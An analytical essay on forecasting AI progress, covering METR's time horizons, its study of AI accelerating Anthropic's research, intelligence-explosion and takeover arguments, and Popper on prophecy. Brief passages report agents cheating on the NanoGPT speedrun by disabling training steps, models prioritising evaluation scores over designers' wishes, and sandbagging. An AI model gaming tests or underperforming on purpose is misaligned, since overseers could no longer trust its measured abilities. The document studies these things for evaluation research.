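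Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to follow a similar course. They consider it transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit the pace of its effects more than how fast capabilities improve. If AI designs a hundred promising drugs in a week, researchers still have to test them in clinical trials that take years. Narayanan and Kapoor also call AI a "normal" technology, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they explain that normal does not mean mundane or predictable.

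The company that He and colleagues studied fits this view well. It had unlimited AI tools, a public target and a workforce of programmers, yet it took ten months to double one measure of output. AI raised output by 44% in newer code repositories but by only about 12% in those created before 2022, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Few hospitals or government offices will have such favourable conditions.

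People who expect AI to replace whole workers think the comparison with electricity is misleading. They argue that an AI that could do an entire office job would not need the workplace redesigned, because it could use the same email account and software as the employee it replaced and report to the same manager. It could also plan the reorganisation of everything else, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. Established companies might refuse to adopt it, but the economy would still change, because new companies staffed almost entirely by AI could offer the same services for less and take their customers. For theahura, the whole debate depends on whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human abilities, and if it does, it is "almost tautological" that no jobs will be left for people.

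Theahura's conclusion about jobs follows less directly. A law can require a human judge, and some customers will pay for a human nurse. While computing power is scarce, people could also keep the jobs in which AI's advantage over them is smallest. But the argument about adoption doesn't depend on every job disappearing. If AI could do most office jobs without supervision, the slow spread of electricity would be a poor guide to how quickly companies would adopt AI.

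For now, Kapoor and colleagues have the better description, because agents still need people to check their work. Even on self-contained freelance projects, the best agent matches a human professional less than half the time. If agents needed much less supervision, the delay between a new capability and its widespread use should shrink, and companies with very few employees should start winning business from large ones. If the delay stayed the same even as agents became reliable, that would be strong evidence that organisations determine how quickly AI is adopted.

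Some delays would remain even with perfect AI workers. A trial of a drug's effects over five years takes five years, unless regulators accept another kind of evidence. Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who point out such bottlenecks without asking how to reduce them. They ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. Forecasters who treat today's delays as permanent could therefore underestimate growth, but those who ignore the delays need to explain who will remove them and when.

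### Market prices instead of capability charts

Hanania says that people who think AI is a normal technology, himself included, prefer to look at market indicators, while those who expect unlimited prosperity or destruction listen to people in the industry. A critic had objected that METR's time horizons, Epoch AI's index and the research benchmark RE-Bench all show rapid exponential growth, and that extending these trends suggests very short timelines. Hanania replies by citing an article by Naam, which he takes to indicate that such graphs can be misleading.

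Share prices have an advantage over capability charts as forecasts of economic impact. An investor in a software company has to consider whether AI can write code, whether customers will buy it, what it costs to run, how regulators will react and whether a competitor will do it more cheaply. Capability charts cover only the first of these. Investors also lose money when they are wrong, whereas people who post extrapolated curves usually lose nothing.

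A share price reflects the profits investors expect a company to make, and those profits can differ greatly from the company's effect on the economy. If many companies sell equally good AI, competition may pass most of the benefit to customers, so output could rise sharply while AI companies earn little. A few dominant suppliers could also earn huge profits without raising total output much.

Recent share prices offer some support for Hanania's caution. According to Furman, the value of seven companies central to the AI buildout has more than tripled since ChatGPT launched in November 2022, while the rest of the US market has risen by about half. For the rest of the market, that is roughly 11% a year over four years, which is healthy but not extraordinary. Investors seem to expect very large profits for the companies that supply AI, but other companies' share prices show no clear sign of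 explosive growth across the economy.

The same figures are also a reason not to trust share prices too much. In late 2022 investors valued those seven companies at less than a third of their current value. Unless the rise reflects developments nobody could have foreseen, investors either badly underestimated AI then or are overestimating it now. People who followed capability trends in 2022 had information that share prices did not yet fully reflect.

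Long-term interest rates would be a broader indicator than the share prices of a few companies. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which should push up interest rates after inflation. But borrowing to build data centres also pushes them up, as does a central bank trying to restrain the extra demand, so high rates could come from the investment boom alone. Low rates would be more informative, because they would suggest that savers with a lot of money at stake do not expect explosive growth soon.

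## From capability trends to forecasts of catastrophe

Hospitals and government offices may take decades to reorganise around AI, but that delay would do little to prevent the catastrophe that some AI researchers fear. In their argument, only the companies that build AI have to adopt it. Such a company can use a new model for its own research as soon as the model is ready, without waiting for customers to trust it.

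In September 2025, Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* presented the version of the argument made by Tom Davidson of the nonprofit Forethought. Davidson thinks fewer than a hundred top researchers may be behind today's biggest advances in AI. If a model could do research at their level, a company could run thousands or millions of copies of it. The copies would develop a better model, and copies of that model would develop the next one sooner. Davidson's estimates include a thousandfold leap in capabilities within a year, while a study based on interviews with AI researchers put the speed-up at two to 20 times.

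People in the field call such a burst an *intelligence explosion*. They expect it to end in *superintelligence*, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every domain. Humans would then lose control of the systems, or somebody would use them to do enormous damage.

| Link in the argument | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| AI gets better at research tasks | Capability trends, if the test tasks resemble research |
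| Research speeds up | Company records, experiments with and without AI, and a change in the slope of a capability trend |
| The speed-up feeds itself | How much harder each further advance is, and whether chips or data run short |
| Superintelligence appears | Very little so far, because no test reaches that level |
| Control fails, or misuse is devastating | What AI systems try to do, how well safeguards hold, and how attackers and defenders behave |

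Whether the loop runs away depends on how much each new generation of models speeds up research and how much harder each is to develop than the last. Suppose each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast and is 1.2 times as hard to develop as the one before. The wait for a new generation shrinks by a fifth each time, from 12 months to 9.6, then 7.7, and infinitely many generations would arrive within five years. If each generation is instead 1.8 times as hard to develop, the wait grows by a fifth each time, from 12 months to 14.4, then 17.3, even though AI speeds up research just as much.

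### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed outside evidence so far on whether this loop has started. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and internal surveys. It also held about 15 interviews with key Anthropic staff. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

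The 1.9-fold acceleration that made the headlines comes from Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. At that rate, the company's scores would rise nearly as much in the year from October 2025 as in the two years before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered evidence other than benchmarks, and most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Their judgement covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that a program or a language model can grade.

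The confidence interval accounts for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models or the way the index spaces its scores. According to Brinsa, other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. This range supports Lewis's objection to treating index points as equal steps.

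METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. That matches the speed-up the AI Futures Project used to calculate its new dates.

To reach the 80%, METR had to rule out other causes of the acceleration, including Anthropic's increasing use of computing power to train its models. Companies had been increasing training compute for years, so the old trend already reflected that growth. Compute could explain a steeper trend only if it had started growing faster. METR had access to Anthropic's figures and was confident that faster compute growth did not cause the acceleration.

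Rodriguez goes through other possible causes of the acceleration in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted. The timing also fits AI as the cause, because scores began to rise faster in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar pattern in the amount of code its engineers merged. The amount was flat until 2024, rose in 2025 when Claude began to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 when models began to work alone for longer.

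One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they try far more of them. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up, and staff disagreed about how much of it came from AI. AI also still worked mostly as an assistant. By August, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

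This is fairly good evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The evidence that this speed-up leads to further speed-ups is weaker, because it is mainly that METR didn't find a major bottleneck or strong diminishing returns.

### From "twice as fast" to dates for disaster

Within weeks, several prominent people in AI safety warned of disaster, and Mother Jones collected some of their statements. Kokotajlo wrote that it seems "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", though his project's forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development. METR's Cotra said some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". She expects the resulting systems would be able to overpower humanity very easily, but only "if we go through this feedback loop".

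Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones called such an early date an outlier. Even most people who worry about these risks think such a disaster is more likely to be a few years away than a few months.

Rodriguez gave the extrapolation behind some of these dates. If the speed-up keeps climbing, two years of progress could take one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. This pattern is a hyperbola, which METR had found fit its older time-horizon data much worse than an exponential did.

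METR's index data show a single change, from a slower rate to a faster one. Rodriguez's sequence requires the rate to double repeatedly, and one increase is weak evidence that it will. METR did see signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and it listed them among the reasons its estimate could be too low.

After reading METR's report, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance that AI companies build superintelligence within a year at about one in three. If they do, he thinks AI systems will probably take over. If "probably" means 60%, the chance of a takeover by this route is about 20%. METR's measurements are a reason to change the first estimate, but they contain almost no information about the second, which depends on what goals AI systems would have and whether people could stop them.

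On the day it published the Anthropic study, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, even though it thought research might already have sped up enough to cross Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### One jump, or one company catching up

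Toby Ord, who proposed the alternative curve for time horizons, thinks METR's headline figure overstates the acceleration. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off gain. Allowing for this, he estimates that progress was about 1.4 times as fast as before. Suppose, for illustration, that scores used to rise by 10 points a year and then rose by 19. If 5 of the 19 came from a one-off gain, the underlying rate is 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old one.

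Shlegeris replies that the test scores were just the only part of the analysis that Anthropic did not redact, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. Public evidence also counts against a single jump. Zvi notes that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos with the same pace before and after, but that this explanation is hard to maintain once Anthropic's newer internal models are included, because they kept improving at the faster rate after the supposed jump.

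The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist raises a different objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, accepting that Anthropic sped up but denying that AI research as a whole did. The pace of improvement on Epoch AI's index nearly doubled in 2024, but this came almost entirely from OpenAI, and Anthropic's models showed no sign of it. Anthropic's scores began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025. If AI-assisted research had caused a second acceleration across the industry, the best models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, but each company's pace has doubled only once, at different times.

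On this account, Anthropic learned to train reasoning models at scale about a year after OpenAI did. Reasoning models could plausibly have had an effect of this size, because Epoch AI found that they improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. AI coding agents were not yet good enough to have caused OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, so a company's progress can double without them.

OpenAI's report of 18 November fits this explanation better than METR's. On a similar index, OpenAI found only a small increase in the rate at which its models were improving, according to Mother Jones. Many of its employees use AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. If heavy use of AI were enough to double a company's progress, OpenAI's progress should have sped up as well. This doesn't refute METR's estimate, because Anthropic may use AI better or the two companies' indexes may differ in important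 ways. But it is a strong reason not to assume that every leading company is accelerating as Anthropic did.

METR considered this possibility and acknowledged that Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when compared with other companies' models, either because Anthropic was catching up or because its models were less tuned to the tests. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the finding with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced. The next year of scores should help show which explanation is right. If Anthropic was only catching up, its scores should keep rising at about their current rate, while a feedback loop should make them rise faster.

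Todd had raised a similar question about revenue in spring 2026. Anthropic's revenue was growing much faster than OpenAI's, but part of that growth could come from taking market share, which would not make the industry grow faster.

### How much of the speed-up came from computing power

Imas and Garicano, the economists who attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs, do not have to dispute METR's finding about training compute. AI companies also use large amounts of computing power for experiments, most of which never become part of a released model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, bases a detailed version of this objection on a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

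progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Research needs labour, which here includes work done by AI, to come up with ideas, and compute to test them. If research compute stayed the same, labour would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of progress.

Some estimates for Anthropic are that high. Staff had estimated that they were working about four times as fast as normal, which would multiply the pace by 2.1. The twelvefold speedup from their informal polls would multiply it by 3.9. Kwa estimated that researchers had become about 2.5 times as productive, which would multiply it by only 1.7, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions. AI could therefore account for most or all of the acceleration even if Anthropic had bought no extra chips.

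Tadepalli objects that Anthropic had a strong reason to buy more chips. When researchers can test more ideas, each additional chip becomes more useful, so a company should increase its research compute along with its researchers' productivity. If both double, the pace doubles too, but doubling productivity alone would raise it only 1.46 times. By this count, AI accounts for 46% of the extra speed. Tadepalli's own estimate of AI's share is also below 50%, compared with METR's 80%.

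A company can copy an AI researcher almost for free, but it has to pay for chips and wait for them. This difference matters even if Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made it worth buying, which would still make AI the underlying cause. If labour became 100 times as productive and research compute stayed the same, the formula implies that progress would be about 13 times as fast. With 100 times the compute as well, it would be 100 times as fast. A feedback loop that needs ever more chips would slow down when money or factories ran short. Tadepalli concludes that his result favours regulations that restrict research compute.

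Even the thirteenfold figure may be too high, because Greenblatt's formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of one. With a lower elasticity, a fixed supply of research compute would cap the pace, no matter how many AI researchers a company ran.

### The evidence that Anthropic removed

Outsiders cannot settle these disagreements because Anthropic redacted parts of the report, about 100 pages long, that METR submitted. The redactions removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including much of the reasoning behind the 80%. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase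 the risks that worry METR.

METR says the hidden evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. But it also says much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine them, so publishing everything might not have produced agreement. For now, the public must rely on METR's judgement far more than METR considers ideal, and Cotra has called for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

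How much readers should rely on METR depends partly on its independence. It takes no money from AI companies, but it needs their permission to see their data. One of the report's authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

Anthropic's private figures are evidence that METR did not exaggerate the acceleration, but they don't show how much of it came from AI. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Using the private numbers, METR calculated 1.97 for one of the main indicators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid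 slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

### Cybersecurity as a partial test

It is too early to check forecasts of superintelligence against outcomes. Cybersecurity allows a limited check, because researchers have measured AI's ability to attack computer systems, people have predicted harm from it, and some of the outcomes are known. Harm from hacking also doesn't require a feedback loop in AI research, so readers who reject the idea of an intelligence explosion still have reason to consider this risk.

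AI's hacking ability grew quickly in 2026. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much better the model was at finding them in practice. The number of flaws Mythos found doesn't measure that improvement, because it doesn't show how many an older model would have found with the same effort.

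In December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The network was well secured, and the institute had not planted a way in. But the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start.

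Switching off the safeguards is reasonable when testing what a model can do, since attackers may find ways around them. But the result is poor evidence of how often such attacks would succeed against real companies, where a security team might notice the intruder and disconnect the affected machines. The test did not measure how well a model performs when that happens.

In October 2026, many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, before the sites could install fixes. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, and word had leaked early. PHP's developers released urgent fixes on 21 October. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among the organisations that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*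 (2026).

By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). This counts against the idea that a serious flaw plus capable AI leads to widespread damage within days, but it doesn't show that the fear was baseless. Five days is a short time, some victims may not have noticed an intrusion, and the warnings led organisations to take precautions that may have prevented attacks. AI also helped the defenders, because the audits gave PHP's developers a chance to fix the flaws.

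For the same reason, a single emergency is a poor test of a forecast of harm. A forecaster who says attacks will follow unless websites install fixes quickly can be right even if no attacks follow. Judging such forecasts would require many cases, with records of how quickly defenders acted and how much damage occurred.

### Why low scores are more informative than high ones

For a catastrophe caused by a particular ability, three things have to happen, and their probabilities multiply:

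P(harm) = P(able) × P(attempt, if able) × P(defences fail, if attempted)

An attempt to cause harm could come from a person who misuses the model or from the model itself. Suppose careful tests leave only a 2% chance that a model has the ability a certain kind of harm requires. The probability that the model is used to cause that harm, or causes it itself, is then at most 2%, even if many people would like to misuse the model and all defences are weak. If the tests instead show that the model certainly has the ability, the probability could still be anything from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, depending on whether an attempt is made and whether defences stop it. Capability tests can therefore support the claim that a model cannot yet do a certain kind of harm, but they don't show that a capable model will lead to it.

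A low score is reassuring only if the test drew out the model's full capability. A model can score badly because it lacked the right tools, ran out of computing budget, or deliberately underperformed, which researchers call *sandbagging*. For its evaluation of GPT-5, METR (2025) asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. METR warned that extending this approach to much more capable models would take considerable work.

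The evidence also has to be good enough to detect the ability. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited a survey of how its staff used models as part of its case that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. The sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it automated all of it.

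Even a thorough test rules out only the ability it covers. A model that is bad at designing biological weapons might still be able to attack a power grid, and a low score on METR's software tasks is weak evidence of how persuasive a model is. The result can also become outdated if a company improves the model or gives it better tools after the test.

In October 2026, METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against people's intentions was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training, which is meant to give models acceptable goals. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods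 would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

There is some evidence about what current models try to do, but it comes from their behaviour, not from capability trends. According to Mother Jones, an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face showed a tendency among models to prioritise good evaluation scores over their designers' wishes. This is a reason to doubt that a model will do what its developers intended, but it falls well short of showing that a model would try to take control from people.

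If models keep improving, companies will lose the argument that their systems are too weak to cause a catastrophe, and will need better evidence about goals, safeguards and defences instead. This has begun in cybersecurity. Since the UK institute's December result, companies can no longer credibly argue that the best models are too weak to break into a well-secured network that nobody is actively defending.

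## Ways to keep a measurement separate from a prophecy

The philosopher Karl Popper criticised *historicism*, his name for the belief that history follows laws towards a fixed end, in the lecture "Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences" and the book *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). His main target was Marxism. He distinguished conditional predictions ("if X takes place, then Y will take place") from unconditional prophecies, which state only that Y will take place.

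Popper accepted that scientists can sometimes make unconditional prophecies, such as the date of an eclipse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought astronomers could do this because they know the laws of motion and the current state of the solar system, which, unlike human society, is isolated, stable and repetitive.

Popper also thought historicists confused trends with laws. A law of nature holds everywhere, but a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reprints one of his examples. Marx saw a trend towards accumulating factories, machines and other means of production, but nobody should expect that trend to persist in a rapidly shrinking population. Popper advised people to keep trying to imagine conditions under which a trend would disappear.

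Some historicists protected their predictions by leaving out the date. In *Philosophy and Ideology*, Jordan (1963) reports that the Bolshevik theorist Nikolai Bukharin claimed social science could predict as natural science does, but only the direction of events, not their timing. No observation in any given year could refute such a prediction, including "AI will replace us all sooner or later".

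### Where Popper was too strict

Popper's best-known argument against historicism is that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge influences it and nobody can know today what people will only discover tomorrow. The argument applies directly to AI research, which adds to knowledge.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what nobody knows yet, then nobody knows it, but people may still foresee some of what others will come to know. In the early twentieth century, some people predicted television without understanding how to build it. A reviewer in Partisan Review (1959) argued that knowledge changes history only once a society accepts it, and that acceptance depends on the society's needs and abilities, which people can observe as tendencies and project into the future.

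A more practical objection is that forecasts based on some trends have a good record. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) collected historical costs for 53 technologies. They forecast each cost using only data from before a chosen date, then compared the forecast with what happened. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. Because the errors followed a regular pattern, Farmer and Lafond could attach probabilities to new forecasts. They estimated a roughly 5% chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

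In their simplest model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If the shocks have a standard deviation of *K* and the forecaster estimates the trend from *m* years of data, a forecast *τ* years ahead has an error with a standard deviation of

*K* × √(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first term under the root comes from future shocks and the second from errors in the estimated slope. METR has about seven years of data. If a typical yearly shock to its time horizons were one doubling, a forecast one year ahead would typically be off by a factor of about two, and one five years ahead by a factor of nearly eight.

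Popper was therefore wrong to rule out trend-based predictions that come with probabilities, but his point that trends depend on conditions still applies. Technologies do not all improve by some general law. The cost of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years, and nuclear power has become two to three times as expensive. Farmer and Lafond's evidence is also about costs, and nobody has a comparable record for time horizons. Anyone who extends METR's trend line should name the conditions it depends on, such as growing spending on chips, and say what observation would show that one of them has failed.

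### Rewriting a headline

In December 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. A newspaper could have turned this into "AI already does half your working day, and by 2028 it will do your whole month". The table separates the measurement, the extended trend and the claim about the workplace that this invented headline combines.

| Kind of statement | Rewritten claim |
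|---|---|
| Measurement | METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person new to the problem 4 hours 49 minutes (95% confidence interval: 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes). |
| Projection | If the best models' horizon doubles every four months from November 2025, it will reach a working month of 167 hours in August 2027. If it doubles every seven months, it will do so in November 2028. |
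| Forecast | There is a 14% chance that, by 31 December 2028, at least a tenth of large US software companies will tell a survey named in advance that they routinely hand month-long projects to AI agents. |

A year later, readers could begin to check the projection. Doubling every four months implies a horizon of about 39 hours in November 2026, and doubling every seven months implies 16. The reported figure for GPT-6 Astra was about 40 hours, so the faster projection has been more accurate so far, although METR had since changed its tasks.

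The 14% comes from three invented probabilities:

- The trend holds, and METR publishes a horizon of at least 167 hours by the end of 2027: 0.7.
- The result transfers to real work, and agents complete at least half of companies' month-long software projects acceptably: 0.5.
- Companies adopt the agents in time for the survey: 0.4.

Multiplying the three factors gives 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.14. Splitting the forecast this way helps two people find where they disagree. A programmer might accept the 0.7 but reject the 0.5, while a manager might think only the 0.4 is wrong.

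### When multiplying probabilities misleads

Critics call this kind of calculation the multiple-stage fallacy because it tends to give answers that are too low. Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. But people often judge each step by itself and forget how much they would have learned from the earlier successes.

Suppose the forecaster thinks two situations are equally likely. In the first, AI is improving broadly, and the three steps have chances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. In the second, AI is improving mainly at tasks a program can grade, and the chances are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The averages are still 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, but the chance that all three steps succeed is about 50% in the first situation and 1% in the second, or about 26% overall. Multiplying the averages gives only 14%, which is too low because success at one step makes the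 first situation more likely, and so makes success at the next step more likely too.

Other routes can lead to the same outcome. Companies might learn to divide month-long projects into short tasks, so they could hand the work to agents even if METR's trend stalled. If such routes have a 10% chance of working when the original route fails, the total probability of the outcome rises to about 33%.

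Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake by listing many routes and overestimating each. Ten independent routes with a 2% chance each give an 18% chance that at least one succeeds. If the forecaster puts each at 5%, the total becomes 40%. When ten steps must all succeed, someone who never gives a step more than 80% will end up with at most 11%, however strong the argument is. Forecasters can check their result by also estimating the final outcome directly and looking for the reason if the two answers differ widely.

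### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast about AI can influence the people who build AI, whereas predicting an eclipse doesn't change when it happens. Popper called a prediction's influence on the predicted event the Oedipus effect. In the Greek myth, a prophecy that Oedipus will kill his father leads his parents to abandon him as a baby, so he later kills his father without recognising him.

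Companies that want the highest point on METR's chart have a reason to train their models on tasks like the ones METR uses, and METR notes that any task a program can grade can be used for training. If time horizons then rise steeply, the people who predicted the rise will look right, partly because companies responded to the chart.

Investment can have a similar effect. If investors see a steep trend and pay for more chips, those chips help the trend continue. People on Wall Street follow the chart closely, but nobody has measured how much money has been invested because of it.

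Moore's law is the best-known case of a projection that came true partly because an industry worked towards it. From the 1990s until 2016, chipmakers and their suppliers published shared roadmaps that set out what each new generation of chips would require. A supplier could invest in new equipment because it expected its customers and competitors to keep the same pace.

Time horizon is a less reliable target than transistor count. A chipmaker could meet its target only by putting more transistors on its chips, but an AI company can reach a longer measured time horizon partly by preparing for the test.

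A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. If a warning about dangerous AI leads governments to slow development, the danger may never appear, and the warning will seem mistaken. Forecasters can avoid this by publishing two forecasts, one that assumes a slowdown and one that doesn't. They also need to define the slowdown in advance, for example as a law that delays a leading company's training run by at least three months. Otherwise they could blame any failed prediction on a slowdown.

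### What error bars and dated forecasts have achieved

METR's notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable helped careful readers, but others still treated the figure for Claude Mythos Preview as exact. The highlighted number is easier to repeat than the range around it. For results above 16 hours, METR might do better to publish only a range, such as "between 8.5 and 55 hours".

METR also warns that the chart leaves out some of the most capable models, because METR can test only a limited number. A gap between two points may therefore reflect METR's workload more than a pause in progress.

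Dated forecasts have achieved more. Todd used them to show that most forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks, and the forecasters behind "AI 2027" used theirs to calculate how far reality lagged behind their scenario. The main weakness of dated forecasts is that the measurement may no longer exist by then. Cotra's guess of a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of 2026 was useful only if METR could still measure a horizon that long. A good forecaster therefore names the version of the test and explains what will count as the result if nobody publishes a number. Forecasters can also test a method on old data, as Farmer and Lafond did, to learn how large its errors were without waiting years.

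### Measuring money instead of hours

Readers can infer little about economic impact from time horizons, even when these are stated carefully. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed the *expenditure horizon*, a measure that accounts for cost. People and an AI agent try to improve the same thing, and METR compares how much each improves it on a given budget. Agents usually do better on small budgets and people on large ones. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which they do equally well.

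METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 recorded steps. METR estimated from interviews with two leading contributors that a further 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of work, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. An AI model's estimates of the effort behind past improvements gave a similar figure, but METR considers both figures very uncertain.

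METR then gave agents a version of the program that trained in about 86 seconds and let them spend around $10,000 per run. The resulting horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 made a real improvement of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. Some agents tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before it finished.

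Even if $3,300 buys as much progress from an agent as from a person, a company may not gain much more by running the agent repeatedly. METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches quickly picks them clean, and further runs find little more.

For the same reason, the expenditure horizon overstates how much money the agent saves. A sensible company would switch to people as soon as another dollar bought more progress from them, which happens well before the agent's total cost equals the cost of having people do the same work. If the agent's progress grows with the square root of spending and the horizon is $3,300, the company should switch after spending $825. By then the agent has done work that would have cost $1,650 in human labour, so the saving is $825.

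These amounts are small compared with the estimated $250,000 of human effort that had gone into the speedrun, and METR concluded that agents working alone were not having dramatic effects on the speedrun's progress. METR later found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, but this doesn't contradict the July result, because people at Anthropic direct the agents and the models are newer. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports scores of 81.7% for Claude Fable 5 and 39.4% for Opus 4.8 on a related speedrun. Converting those scores into dollars would require knowing what the same progress would cost people, but they suggest that the $3,300 figure is already out of date.

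The expenditure horizon also works only while people outperform agents on large budgets. Once agents do better at every budget, the human and agent curves no longer cross and the horizon is undefined. METR (2026) discussed alternatives in a follow-up, including the amount an agent must spend to reach a fixed score. That amount can keep falling after agents overtake people, but it is undefined for an agent that never reaches the score.

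Costs also matter for the original time-horizon chart. Ord points out that if the cost of running agents rises faster than their horizons, part of the trend comes from higher spending, and the best agents become less competitive with people. Redwood Research found no sign of this in the tasks it examined. When models completed tasks close to their time horizon, they cost much less than people, and the ratio of model cost to human cost did not rise with newer models. The comparison covers only successful runs and leaves out the time people spend checking, so it doesn't show that delegating work is always cheap.

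Company reports on research acceleration are even closer to what people want to know, but they disagree. Depending on the source, AI has roughly doubled the productivity of technical staff, quadrupled it, or increased the amount of merged code eightfold. These figures measure different things, and the first two rely on people's impressions of their own speed. In one Anthropic survey, 4 of 18 respondents thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. If two respondents had answered differently, that share could have been 11% or 33% instead of 22%.

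In December 2026, according to Zvi, OpenAI shared the *perplexity* of its base models over time and suggested it as a way to track progress and help pace AI development. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Companies can calculate it without writing harder tasks every few months. But a base model has not had the later training that teaches it to use tools and complete long tasks, so its perplexity can miss much of the recent progress. Perplexity is also less closely related to economic impact than a time horizon is.

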